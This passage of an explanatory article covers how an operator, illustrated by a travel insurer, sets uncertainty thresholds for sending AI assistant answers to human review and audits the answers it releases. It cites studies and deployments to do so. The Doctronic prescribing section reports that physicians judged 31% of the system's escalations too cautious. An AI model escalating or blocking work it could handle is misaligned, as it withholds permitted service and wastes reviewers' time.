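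*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that models often picked one meaning of an ambiguous question and answered it with apparent confidence, so uncertainty scores were lower for these questions than for wrong answers. Neither agreement nor token probabilities revealed the ambiguity, though some models' stated confidence reflected it better.

*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) therefore looks for ambiguity in a question's possible interpretations, not in the spread of answers. Its example is "Who won the championship in 2024?" The insurer could have a model list what the customer might mean and, if the meanings lead to different deadlines, ask her which one she meant. According to *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), knowing that a question is ambiguous also makes uncertainty scores better at predicting errors, but the paper's method needs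 training questions that people have labeled as ambiguous or clear.

### Different answers, almost the same embedding

An embedding that mostly reflects the topic will put two similar queries close together even when a negation, a dose or a date changes the answer. For example, "I declared my asthma. Am I covered?" and "I didn't declare my asthma. Am I covered?" may have opposite answers. A policy could treat 5 mg of a steroid as routine and 50 mg as a sign of serious illness. If an airline announced a strike on June 10, a customer who bought her policy on June 3 may be covered, while one who bought it on June 13 is not.

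A linear model has to give similar error estimates to queries with similar embeddings, such as questions about June 3 and June 13. If the two embeddings are 0.05 apart and the weight vector has length 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the difference between the estimates to five percentage points. This is true even if the assistant always answers the June 3 question correctly and always gets the June 13 question wrong. Reviews of one query also narrow the confidence width for the other. The insurer could reduce the problem by extracting dates, doses and negations from the text and adding them as separate features.

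Software that looks up documents for the assistant can also confuse closely related subjects. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (Julka, 2026) describes a question about which pharaoh is honored by the temple in front of the Osireion, an ancient Egyptian monument. The correct answer is Seti I, but the software retrieved material about Ramesses II, whose temple is next door, and the model's answer was "Ramesses II" all five times.

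### The facts have changed

Suppose the insurer lowers its limit for stolen phones from $800 to $500, but the assistant keeps quoting the old figure. Before the change, reviewers had checked 2,000 answers to "How much do I get for a stolen phone?" and found 20 errors. Now every answer is wrong. Even if reviewers checked all the new answers, the estimated error rate would take 200 more reviews to reach 10%. The estimate may not change, because at 1% the insurer releases these answers without review. The confidence width doesn't grow either, since the matrix V gives a review from last year the same weight as one from today.

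The insurer knows when it changes its own policies, so it can discard the old reviews for those topics on the same day. Changes elsewhere, such as new visa rules, are harder to notice. The model may lack information about them because its training data end at some date. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) gives that date as September 2024 for GPT-5. An assistant that can read current documents is less affected if it finds the right ones.

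### The training data repeat a mistake

Suppose a user asks whether an airline has to pay for their hotel after a storm cancels their flight. Under European Union rules, the airline generally has to provide a hotel, although it doesn't owe the passenger cash compensation. If many web pages confuse the two and say that passengers get nothing after a storm, a model can be trained on a lot of text about the subject and still answer wrongly. Training it on more such pages would only reinforce the mistake.

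A second model may have learned the same mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 46 questions from GPQA, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got 14 of them wrong, and on 10 of those 14 they chose the same wrong option. The models' preferences for particular answer letters would explain only about five of these matches. Shared misconceptions or faulty questions could explain the rest. On one question, every model chose D but the answer key listed B, and the key may be wrong.

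### The statistical model has the wrong shape

An error estimate can also be wrong because its formula cannot fit the real pattern, as when MixUCB used linear models on non-linear data. Suppose the insurer fits a straight line to predict errors from trip length. The assistant is always right about 15-day and 75-day trips, but wrong on 24% of questions like "Does my policy cover a 45-day trip?", because two sets of rules overlap at that length. With equal numbers of reviews at each length, the best-fitting line is flat at 8%. A 10% threshold would release all the answers, and more reviews would only narrow the interval around 8%.

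The Mahalanobis distance, a novelty score, usually assumes that the data in every class forms a bell-shaped cloud with the same proportions. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026), this kind of assumption fitted some image classifiers much better than others, because some networks produced far more extreme values. No single formula for the shape was best for every network, but the distance to the nearest correctly classified training images of the predicted class was always the best measure or close to it. The experiment used only images, but an insurer could compare the two kinds of distance on its own review log.

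### An average that hides the hard cases

The simplest wrong model assumes that different queries share a single error rate. Suppose that in 90% of questions about cancelling because of illness, the customer is ill, and the assistant always answers correctly. In the other 10%, a relative with an existing medical condition is ill, and the assistant answers half of these questions wrongly. The error rate for all these cancellation questions is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%.

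More reviews make the insurer more certain that the average error rate is 5%. If reviewers keep finding errors at that rate, the 95% Hoeffding interval runs from 0% to 11.8% after 400 reviews, and from 3.6% to 6.4% after 10,000. Its upper end falls below the 10% threshold after about 740 reviews, or about 220 with the tighter KL bound. From then on, the insurer releases every answer of this type, including those that are as likely to be wrong as right. The interval is correct for the average error rate, but it doesn't limit the chance of error on each query.

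Splitting the type changes the decision. The table shows what the insurer would conclude from the same 1,000 reviews, using the KL bound.

| Group | Errors found | Estimated error rate | Upper bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All illness questions | 50 of 1,000 | 5% | 7.1% | Release |
| Customer is ill | 0 of 900 | 0% | 0.4% | Release |
| Relative with an existing condition is ill | 50 of 100 | 50% | 63.3% | Review |

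Suppose 200 of these questions arrive each day, 20 of them hard. Releasing all the answers costs $400 in errors and reviewing them all costs $800, so without the split, the insurer should release them. Splitting them lets it review only the 20 hard ones for $80, which prevents all $400 in errors if reviewers make no mistakes.

The split does not have to be perfect. If a keyword rule catches 16 of the 20 hard questions and wrongly flags 9 of the 180 easy ones, reviewers will see 25 queries and find 8 wrong answers. Only about 1% of the remaining 175 answers will be wrong.

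Finding the right split is harder. Reviewers can note why each wrong answer was wrong, and the insurer can look for features that the errors share. But if it searches enough groups, some will look bad by chance. If the true error rate is 5% everywhere and the insurer examines 50 separate groups of 20 reviewed answers, there is a 55% chance that at least one group will have an observed error rate of 20% or more. The insurer should therefore test any promising split on new reviews.

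### When the model's uncertainty reveals an error

A score based on the answer can sometimes separate hard queries from easy ones without anyone specifying how they differ. For example, if the assistant's ten replies agree when the customer is ill but disagree when a relative is ill, sample agreement will separate the two kinds of query.

*Reinforcement Inference* (Sun, 2026) found that DeepSeek-v3.2 was clearly more uncertain, on average, when its answers were wrong than when they were right. The model answered 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions in 14 subjects with up to ten options each. The paper measured uncertainty as the entropy of the model's probabilities for the options, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is 0 when one option has all the probability and about 2.3 when ten options are equally likely. The average entropy was 0.844 for right answers, equivalent to an even choice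 between about 2.3 options, and 1.567 for wrong ones, equivalent to about 4.8 options.

The individual values overlapped considerably, however. Sun's software accepted an answer if its entropy was low and its probability was high, and flagged the others for a second attempt. The results before that second attempt show how well the flag would work for sending answers to people:

| Model | Share of answers flagged | Error rate among flagged answers | Error rate among the rest |
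|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 61% | 57% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-Reasoner | 21% | 68% | 12% |
| Qwen3 30B | 58% | 27% | 20% |
| Qwen3 235B | 65% | 22% | 12% |

With DeepSeek-v3.2, the flagged answers contained 89% of the errors, but about 510 wrong answers were treated as confident and not flagged. The reasoning version, which works through a problem before answering, is more representative of current assistants. A reviewer who read the flagged fifth of its answers would have seen about 60% of its errors. The flag was much less useful for the Qwen models.

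The values 0.844 and 1.567 may not carry over to an assistant that reasons before answering. DeepSeek-v3.2 answered only 14% of history questions and 16% of law questions correctly on its first attempt, not much better than guessing among ten options. After the second attempt, its accuracy was 75% in history and 66% in law. Many of the original errors were therefore hasty answers to questions the model could handle, and an assistant that reasons first should make fewer of them.

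Entropy also works better in some subjects than in others. *When an LLM Is Apprehensive About Its Answers* (Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues, 2025) tested how well entropy predicted errors on MMLU-Pro when models gave short answers. For Qwen 72B, the AUROC was 0.83 in biology, 0.73 in mathematics and 0.69 in law. For the smaller Phi-4, it was 0.73, 0.55 and 0.50. Entropy was less useful on questions that required more reasoning. These models are old, so the exact values matter less than the variation between subjects.

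Many providers don't reveal token probabilities, so an operator may have to choose between the model's stated confidence and agreement among repeated samples. On Apple's on-device model, stated confidence averaged about 99%, so it was almost useless. Of the five signals compared in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), only agreement among five samples reliably distinguished right from wrong answers on both trivia and arithmetic.

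Larger models can state their confidence more accurately. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 was right 76% of the time and had a calibration error of about 7 points. Good calibration alone doesn't help find errors, because a model with the same accuracy could be perfectly calibrated by giving every answer 76% confidence. But Opus also did much better than such a model on the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (0.103 against 0.182, where lower is better). Calibration error varied even between models from the same company, with 9 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 34 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

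### Errors that repeated sampling cannot reveal

In Julka's experiment, GPT-4o-mini used retrieved documents to answer each question five times, and wrong answers were often unanimous. All five answers agreed in 42% of the wrong cases when the software found documents through a graph of linked facts, and in 59% when it used ordinary similarity search. Unanimous errors were rare on one set of clinical questions (1 of 12 wrong answers with the graph) but common on questions that required combining several facts.

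More samples helped only a little. On one of those datasets, 79% of wrong answers from similarity search showed no disagreement across five samples, and 68% still showed none in a test with 20. If the software retrieves the same wrong document every time, every new sample is based on that document.

GPT-4o-mini is small and old, and a current model might detect more often that a document doesn't fit the question. But the cause is partly in the retrieval, which a stronger model doesn't fix. The insurer could reword the search for each sample, which might retrieve different documents. Julka also tested accepting an answer only if the samples agreed, the retrieved text supported it and the graph linked it to the question. This raised the share of accepted answers that were right from 69.7% to 91.9%, but the system accepted only 7.7% of answers, and the insurer has to accept 95%.

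In *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models*, Amador Díaz López (2026) studied four small models that start with masked text and fill it in step by step. Each model answered 400 questions 20 times. For 13.4% of the wrong answers, the text settled early in each run and at least 90% of the runs ended with the same answer.

The share of wrong answers that were stable across runs alone must have been much higher. All 20 runs agreed on 84% of the questions. Even if every answer with some disagreement was wrong, at least 56% of the wrong answers must have been unanimous. These percentages are weak evidence about most assistants, which write from left to right and are much larger than the model tested.

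A model can give a wrong answer with high certainty even when it is able to answer the question correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected trivia questions that a model consistently answered correctly. They then added text before each question, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and kept the cases the model now got wrong. Between 10% and 40% of these errors had a certainty score above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

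The models had between 7 and 27 billion parameters, and current assistants are probably less easily distracted. But customers add stories to their questions, and sampling ten answers to the same wording won't show whether the story changed the answer. The insurer could also ask a shorter version of the question and compare the answers.

### Why training and reasoning can make errors more consistent

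Training assistants to follow instructions can make their errors more uniform. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that 68.4% of confident errors by models with this training were identical in all ten new samples. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 for models without the training and 0.51 for models with it. Nearly all assistants have this training, so results from models with it are more relevant to them than results from base models. However, the confident errors were concentrated among lesser-known subjects, so many may not have involved familiar queries.

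Reasoning has a mixed effect, partly because it can make a model's wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. Each model had the same weights in both modes, so differences in training could not explain the results. For each question, Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers drawn at random would match. With reasoning on, this chance rose in all ten comparisons, including from 59% to 77% for the larger model on MMLU-Pro, and from 30% to 49% on a set of mathematics problems.

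Reasoning also made errors rarer. On average, the share of questions that a model answered correctly in fewer than half of its eight samples fell from 37% to 14%. An operator who turns reasoning on can expect fewer errors, but agreement among samples may miss a larger share of those that remain. Other scores can change even more. With reasoning off, the smaller model's high-probability answers were more likely to be right than its other answers, but with reasoning on they were less likely to be right. Operators should retest their scores whenever they change this setting.

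Althoubi also cites an experiment by Tan and colleagues in which semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for errors that varied between samples, but only 0.46 for those that were the same in all 15. The second result follows almost directly from how they chose the errors, because semantic entropy is lowest when every sample agrees. An operator needs to know how common errors that are the same in every sample are.

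### What recent frontier models show

Ku's results suggest that comparing a model's repeated answers can still reveal many errors, even when the model is very accurate. GPT-5 answered 1,037 questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, five times each. Its first answer was wrong on about 28 questions, and a majority vote corrected 18 of them. All five answers agreed on 92.8% of the questions. A reviewer who checked the other 75 or so would have found at least those 18 errors, because a vote can only correct the first answer when the five answers differ. Voting corrected 13 of about 30 errors for Claude Opus 4 and 14 of about 25 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

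Ku stresses the remaining errors, on which models typically gave the same wrong answer all five times. But finding 18 of 28 errors by reviewing 7% of answers would be a very good result for an operator with limited review capacity. LSAT questions contain all the information needed to answer them, so they are more like questions about a policy the assistant can read than questions about outside facts.

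Ding's results for a newer model are less encouraging. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 48 GPQA questions ten times each. On 88% of the questions, at least eight of the ten answers agreed, but 36% of those majority answers were wrong, so about 15 of the model's 20 errors had high agreement. For GPT-4.1, 48% of high-agreement answers were wrong. The problem that small models had on MedMCQA therefore also occurs in more capable ones.

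The sample is small, and some of the answer keys may be wrong. Ding asked the Claude models for direct answers, and an assistant with more room to reason might do better. Most customers' questions are also easier than GPQA. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less consistent than Opus 4.7 but slightly more accurate (63% against 58%), and only 20% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. An operator therefore can't assume that a threshold on agreement will work as well after switching to a more expensive model.

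## Setting and checking a threshold on a running assistant

Suppose the travel insurer switches its assistant to a newer model. The old threshold may not suit the new model, so the insurer needs to set another. It chooses the costs and has reviewers label a sample of answers. It then uses the labels to estimate error probabilities from a combination of signals, and sets a threshold on the estimate. After the release, it audits accepted answers at random and uses the results to revise the threshold if necessary.

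### Costs and a labeled sample

A review still costs the insurer $4 and a wrong answer $40, so if reviewers make no mistakes, an answer is worth reviewing when its probability of being wrong is above 10%. The insurer's managers also want at most 3% of accepted answers to be wrong.

The insurer runs the new model on 3,000 recent queries picked at random, and reviewers check every answer. This costs $12,000 and takes all the reviewers six days. The sample has to include answers that look safe, because most of the answers the insurer releases will look safe. A sample drawn from complaints, or from queries the old system deferred, would contain more errors than a random one. Reviewers also shouldn't see the uncertainty scores, which could influence their judgment.

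The insurer fits the error estimate on 1,000 of the labeled answers and sets the threshold on the other 2,000, because an estimate usually looks more accurate on the answers used to fit it than on new ones.

### Combining several signals

Logistic regression is a simple way to turn several signals into one error probability. It adds them up on the scale of log-odds, ln(e/(1 − e)), which keeps the estimate e between 0 and 1. Suppose the weights that best explain the 1,000 labels give

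ln(e/(1 − e)) = 1 − 5a + w + t

Here a is sample agreement, w is the root term of the confidence width, and t adjusts for the topic. The table applies this invented formula to four queries.

| Query | Agreement | Root term | Topic adjustment | Estimated error probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of address | 0.6 | 0.1 | −1.1 | 5% |
| Crushed didgeridoo | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 5% |
| Delayed baggage | 1.0 | 0.1 | +1.5 | 8% |
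| Missed connection | 0.6 | 0.1 | +0.9 | 27% |

If we looked only at agreement, the baggage answer would look safest, and the address answer would look as doubtful as the missed-connection answer. The labels also determine how much the width matters. If the assistant answers unfamiliar queries just as well as familiar ones, the weight on w will be close to zero.

If 4% of the new model's answers are wrong, the 1,000 labeled answers will include about 40 errors. That is too few to estimate separate adjustments for dozens of topics, so the insurer should group the rare topics or keep their adjustments close to zero.

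An operator that runs its own model can also use the model's internal state. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, fitted a logistic regression to the last hidden layer of a 2-billion-parameter model. Almost all the questions came from SQuAD, and the model answered 81% of them correctly. The regression separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.88. Classifiers that used only the text of the question, passage and answer reached 0.80, so an operator that rents its model has a usable alternative.

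The average token probability also reached 0.80, but only when the researchers averaged over the answer itself. It fell to 0.64 when they averaged over the whole output, which included formatting and a longer explanation.

The model's stated confidence had a much smaller calibration error than the regression (7 points against 22), but its AUROC was close to 0.5. The stated confidence took only eight values across 10,705 answers, which left few places to put a threshold. The regression's scores were too low, which an operator can correct by mapping each score to the accuracy observed at that score. At a threshold of 0.5, 95% of the answers the regression accepted were right, and it accepted 76% of all the right answers. Mapping scores to observed accuracy cannot improve their order. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) makes the same point and suggests trying richer inputs when a score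 has lost the distinctions that matter.

The regression's advantage shrank on datasets it was not trained on. An insurer that adds a new kind of policy should therefore label some answers about that policy before relying on the old weights.

### A threshold with a guarantee

The insurer now tests possible thresholds on the other 2,000 labeled answers. It wants to be 95% confident that at most 3% of accepted answers will be wrong. To avoid picking a threshold that passed by luck, it could divide the permitted 5% chance of failure among the thresholds, as in Dong and Shinnou's theorem. A method called Learn then Test also lets the insurer test the thresholds in a fixed order without dividing the 5%.

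The insurer chooses the order for testing the thresholds before it sees the results, starting with the most cautious. At each threshold, it calculates the one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the error rate of the accepted answers. It moves to the next threshold only if the bound is below 3%, and it uses the last threshold that passed.

| Highest error probability accepted | Answers accepted | Wrong answers among them | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
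|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,200 | 6 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 1,600 | 18 | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 1,800 | 29 | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| 15% | 1,900 | 40 | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| 25% | 1,940 | 48 | 2.5% | 3.1% |

The insurer stops at 25%, although the observed error rate there is below 3%, and sets the threshold at 15%. It could choose a threshold whose true error rate is above 3% only if the first such threshold in the order passed its test. That single test gives a wrong pass at most 5% of the time.

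At a 15% threshold, the system defers 5% of queries, which is exactly what the reviewers can handle. The 10% threshold from the cost rule would send them another 500 a day. About 11% of those answers are wrong, so the extra reviews would cost $2,000 and save at most $2,200. A low error rate can still be too expensive with the guarantee, since a 2% limit would have required the insurer to lower the threshold to 5% and review 2,000 queries a day.

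Conformal risk control, a related method, limits an average loss that cannot rise as the threshold gets stricter. The number of released errors per customer query meets this condition, but the error rate among accepted answers may not, because a stricter threshold can remove a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones.

Both methods assume that future queries and answers resemble the sample. Suppose 10% of accepted answers about strikes are wrong, and strikes normally account for 1% of accepted answers. If a large strike raises that share to 20%, the overall error rate rises from 2.1% to about 3.6%, even though the assistant is no worse at any kind of question. Changing the model, the policies or the document search can also invalidate the guarantee, even if customers keep asking the same questions. Adjusting the threshold after looking at the test results can invalidate it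 too.

### Auditing the accepted answers

On the first day after the release, reviewers check the 500 deferred answers and find 200 wrong. This 40% error rate is a poor estimate of the error rate among the 9,500 accepted answers, because the system deferred the 500 for their high uncertainty. Without an audit of accepted answers, the insurer would get feedback only on the deferred ones, which is the selective-feedback trap.

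It therefore picks 190 of the 9,500 accepted answers at random and pays $760 for the extra reviews. Four of the 190 are wrong, or about 2.1%. Each audited answer represents 50 accepted ones, so an estimated 200 accepted answers were wrong that day.

The two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is 0.6% to 5.3%, or about 55 to 500 wrong answers. The chance of finding four or more errors in 190 answers would be 2.5% if the true error rate were 0.6%, as would the chance of finding four or fewer if the rate were 5.3%. One day's audit therefore can't show whether the insurer is meeting its 3% limit. If the next nine days give the same result, the total will be 40 errors in 1,900 audited answers, and the interval will narrow to 1.5% to 2.9%. These figures assume that auditors notice every error, so the insurer should also allow for the ones they miss.

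The insurer can combine the queue and the audit if it weights them correctly. Without weights, they give 204 errors in 690 answers, or 30%. But the system sent every deferred query to a reviewer and only one accepted answer in 50 to an auditor, so each audited answer should count 50 times. The estimate is then 400 errors in 10,000 answers, or 4%. The insurer needs the same weights when it refits its error estimate.

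When considering a new threshold, the insurer can also use reviews of deferred queries to see what would happen if it accepted more answers, but it needs audits to see how many errors it would catch by accepting fewer.

### What a clean audit can miss

If the insurer audits 300 randomly chosen answers and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%.

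This bound is almost useless for a rare type of query. Suppose 1% of accepted answers are about pets, and all of these are wrong while the rest are right. The overall error rate is then 1%, which the clean audit only just rules out. If only 0.2% of accepted answers are about pets, a random audit of 300 answers has a 55% chance of including none of them.

If 1% of answers are about pets, the audit would include about three of them. Even if all three are right, the upper bound on the error rate for pet answers is 63%. Lowering that bound below 10% takes at least 29 pet answers with no errors, and a purely random audit would need about 2,900 answers to include that many.

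The insurer can reach 29 much sooner by sampling each type separately, but it then has to weight the types by how common they are. Suppose auditors check 30 of the day's 95 pet answers and find 6 wrong, then check 160 of the other 9,405 and find 2 wrong. The simple average is 4.2%, but the weighted estimate for all accepted answers is 1.4%. The pet answers, with an estimated error rate of 20%, should go to review. This works only for types the insurer has thought of, since a type can still contain a harder group that doesn't show up in its average.

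### When to revise the threshold

The insurer needs a record of each decision to trace an error back to its cause. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) recommends storing the model version, the predicted probabilities, the threshold and the final routing decision. The insurer should also store the topic and the chance that an auditor would check the answer, because the weights depend on that chance.

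Suppose the insurer lowers its limit for stolen phones again and the assistant keeps quoting the old one. If 1% of accepted answers contain this mistake, the expected number of errors in a day's 190 audits rises only from about 4 to 6, which nobody would notice from one day's total. But over a week, about 13 audited answers would contain the same mistake, so someone who reads the errors should find it quickly. The insurer could then defer every question about stolen phones until it has fixed the assistant.

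The work a revision takes depends on what changed. If only the cost of a review changed, the insurer can calculate a new threshold from the labels it already has. If the insurer changed its definition of a wrong answer, reviewers may be able to regrade the saved answers. If it changed the model, it needs new answers and new labels.

### Qualifying an agent for deployment

These distinctions come from *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Its framework, READY, searches for the cheapest review policy that meets a reliability target, then tests that policy on new cases. Reliability here is the share of all cases that end with the right result, whether the agent or a reviewer produced it.

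Researchers tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system searched the record and gave a verdict with its confidence. The researchers used half of the questions to choose a confidence threshold for each system, aiming for 81% reliability rather than the required 76% to allow for lucky results. They then applied the threshold, unchanged, to the other 375 questions. A system qualified if the 95% lower bound on its reliability was at least 76%.

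Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate without review, at 72.5% and 72.8%. But Sonnet 5 qualified with 29.6% of cases going to review, while GPT-5.4 needed 39.2%. At $20 per review, review for GPT-5.4 would cost $1.92 more per case. The difference came from how well each model's stated confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.68 for Sonnet 5 and 0.60 for GPT-5.4.

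Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would resolve 90% of the cases they received, but no clinician reviewed any cases in this experiment. Sonnet 5's results imply that it kept 264 cases and got 221 right. At the assumed rate, reviewers would resolve about 100 of the other 111, for a total reliability of 85.6%. If reviewers do worse on cases where the model is uncertain, the real figure would be lower. Sonnet 5 would still qualify if reviewers resolved 68% of their cases, but GPT-5.4 would need them to resolve 81%.

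GLM-5.2 sent 10.9% of cases to review and reached 76.2%, just above the target, but it didn't qualify because its lower bound was 72.5%. Gemini-3.1-Pro's stated confidence took only five different values, and the only threshold that met the development target sent every case to review. Across all the targets the researchers tried, 95% of the policies chosen with the safety margin qualified, compared with 46% of those chosen without it.

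A 76% target is low for clinical work, and no policy in the experiment could exceed 90% because the reviewers were right 90% of the time. The comparison between Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 is still useful for choosing a model. The insurer should compare models by how much review they need to meet its error limit, as well as by their accuracy without review.

### Trying a larger model before a person

An operator can reduce the number of reviews by sending doubtful queries to a stronger model first. Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025) tested this in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, using Llama models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on four sets of multiple-choice questions.

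The small model answers first. Then either it or a larger model judges whether the answer is correct, and the software compares the probabilities the judging model gives to "yes" and "no". A Bayesian logistic regression, fitted to 100 labeled answers, turns this comparison into a probability that the answer is correct and its standard deviation. If the standard deviation is too large, the query goes straight to a person. Otherwise, the system releases the answer if the probability is high enough and asks the larger model if it isn't. The larger model's answer also goes to a person if its standard deviation is too large.

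Having the larger model do the checking worked much better. On easy school science questions, the cascade then gained more than twice as much accuracy per unit of computing cost as switching every question to the larger model, and on the harder science questions it gained 38% more. There was no clear benefit on the two medical datasets.

In another test, the system adjusted its thresholds as it received correct answers to the questions it had passed to a person. An error cost ten times as much as asking the person. On three of the four datasets, the cascade had a lower total cost over 1,000 questions than either model used alone with the option to ask a person. The result on MedQA, a set of US medical exam questions, was unclear.

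These models are far weaker than current assistants, but the design has a problem that doesn't depend on their size. The larger model's answer goes to a person only if the standard deviation is large, even if the answer's estimated chance of being correct is low. In a logistic regression, the standard deviation tends to be largest when the probability is near 50%, so this rule catches some doubtful answers. But with enough data, the rule could release answers that are known to be wrong 40% of the time, just as the width rule released the baggage answers. The system learns only from queries it passes to people, so it also needs random audits.

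Consulting a stronger model before deferring to a person can also waste time. In *LoMASA* (2026), an assistant that prepares sales quotes does this with a 27-billion-parameter model. The larger model settled only 1.5% of the decisions about whether to commit to an action. When a smaller model passed a decision to it, this usually only delayed the handover to a person. Before adding such a step, the insurer should count how many deferred queries a stronger model answers correctly and how often it replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

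### Deployments in which uncertainty decides

Simulations of this kind of triage are common. *Pinocchio* (2026) sorted answers to financial questions into those an operator could release, those for a junior analyst and those for a senior one. It rated 571 answers reliable, 27 of which were wrong. It assumed the analysts' accuracy instead of measuring it.

The bank Capital One has put a confidence threshold into production in an assistant that answers questions from its customer support staff using about 8,500 internal documents. *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (Huang, Datla and colleagues, 2025) describes the system. A small neural network reads the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B and estimates how likely the answer is to be right. If the estimate is below the threshold, the software hides the answer. Unlike in deferral, the hidden answer does not go to a reviewer, and the employee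 has to find the information another way.

Without a threshold, 90% of answers were right. At a threshold of 0.5, the system hid 29.9% of answers, and 95% of the rest were right. A threshold of 0.1 gave most of that improvement, with 14.4% of answers hidden and 94% of the rest right. Out of 1,000 answers, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 hides another 155, of which only about 11 to 16 are wrong, depending on which of the paper's rounded figures one uses. That is close to the number of wrong answers the bank would hide by picking 155 at random.

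At Capital One, experts checked and labeled a sample of answers that employees had rated up or down. The researchers deliberately included both kinds of rating, so the 90% may not match the accuracy of all answers. A random audit of the displayed answers would show whether it does.

Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million customers, lets its AI agents answer customers directly. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes five agents that handle subjects such as card deliveries and overdue loans. An agent transfers the conversation to a person if it has low confidence in its reply, can't retrieve the data it needs, or meets a situation its written procedures don't cover. The bank tries new versions on 1% to 5% of conversations before using them more widely.

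For card deliveries, the share of customers who resolved their problem without a person was 29 percentage points higher than with an earlier agent. The satisfaction score rose by 37 points, to within 10 points of the score for human experts. The paper doesn't give the confidence threshold or the error rate among replies that the agents sent. Satisfaction can't replace that error rate, because a customer may be happy with a wrong answer. Gupta and colleagues also note that a bank can raise its AI's satisfaction score by transferring hard cases to people.

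Nubank uses other language models to grade conversations, after checking their grades against those of three human analysts. The grader for failed card replacements agreed with the analysts 82% of the time. Such a grader is useful for comparing versions of an agent, but it couldn't replace the insurer's audit. If a grader correctly judged 82% of right answers and 82% of wrong ones, it would flag about 1,840 of the 9,500 accepted answers, and only 164 of those would be wrong.

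### A trial that began with full review

The company Doctronic is testing an AI system that renews prescriptions in Utah. According to Medical Economics (2026), the system defers to a clinician when it is uncertain or detects something unusual. But in the first phase, a physician had to approve every renewal, so uncertainty did not yet determine which ones people reviewed. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the plan is for physicians to review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the system sends anything, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The system then works alone unless its own rules call for a clinician.

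Reviewing every case, including those the assistant doesn't escalate, avoids selective feedback when testing the escalation rule. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% too cautious.

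Out of 100 requests, about 26 needed a physician's attention, and the system escalated 19 of them. It also escalated about nine that it could have handled. Working alone, it would have renewed six or seven prescriptions for which a physician wanted more information. Those renewals would not necessarily have harmed anyone. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, written about three months into the trial, lists no serious safety incidents and rates the reported disagreements between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk".

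Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out that the physicians worked for Doctronic and the sample was small. The state has started an independent review. The planned 250 reviews per group are also a modest test. Even if physicians agreed with all 250 decisions, the 95% upper bound on the disagreement rate would be 1.2%, and a rare drug interaction might not appear.

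By the end of September, Doctronic had received 2,317 requests, and the AI had completed fewer than 600 of them, according to state data that Nonalgorithmic cites. These figures don't show how many of the rest the system escalated because it was uncertain.
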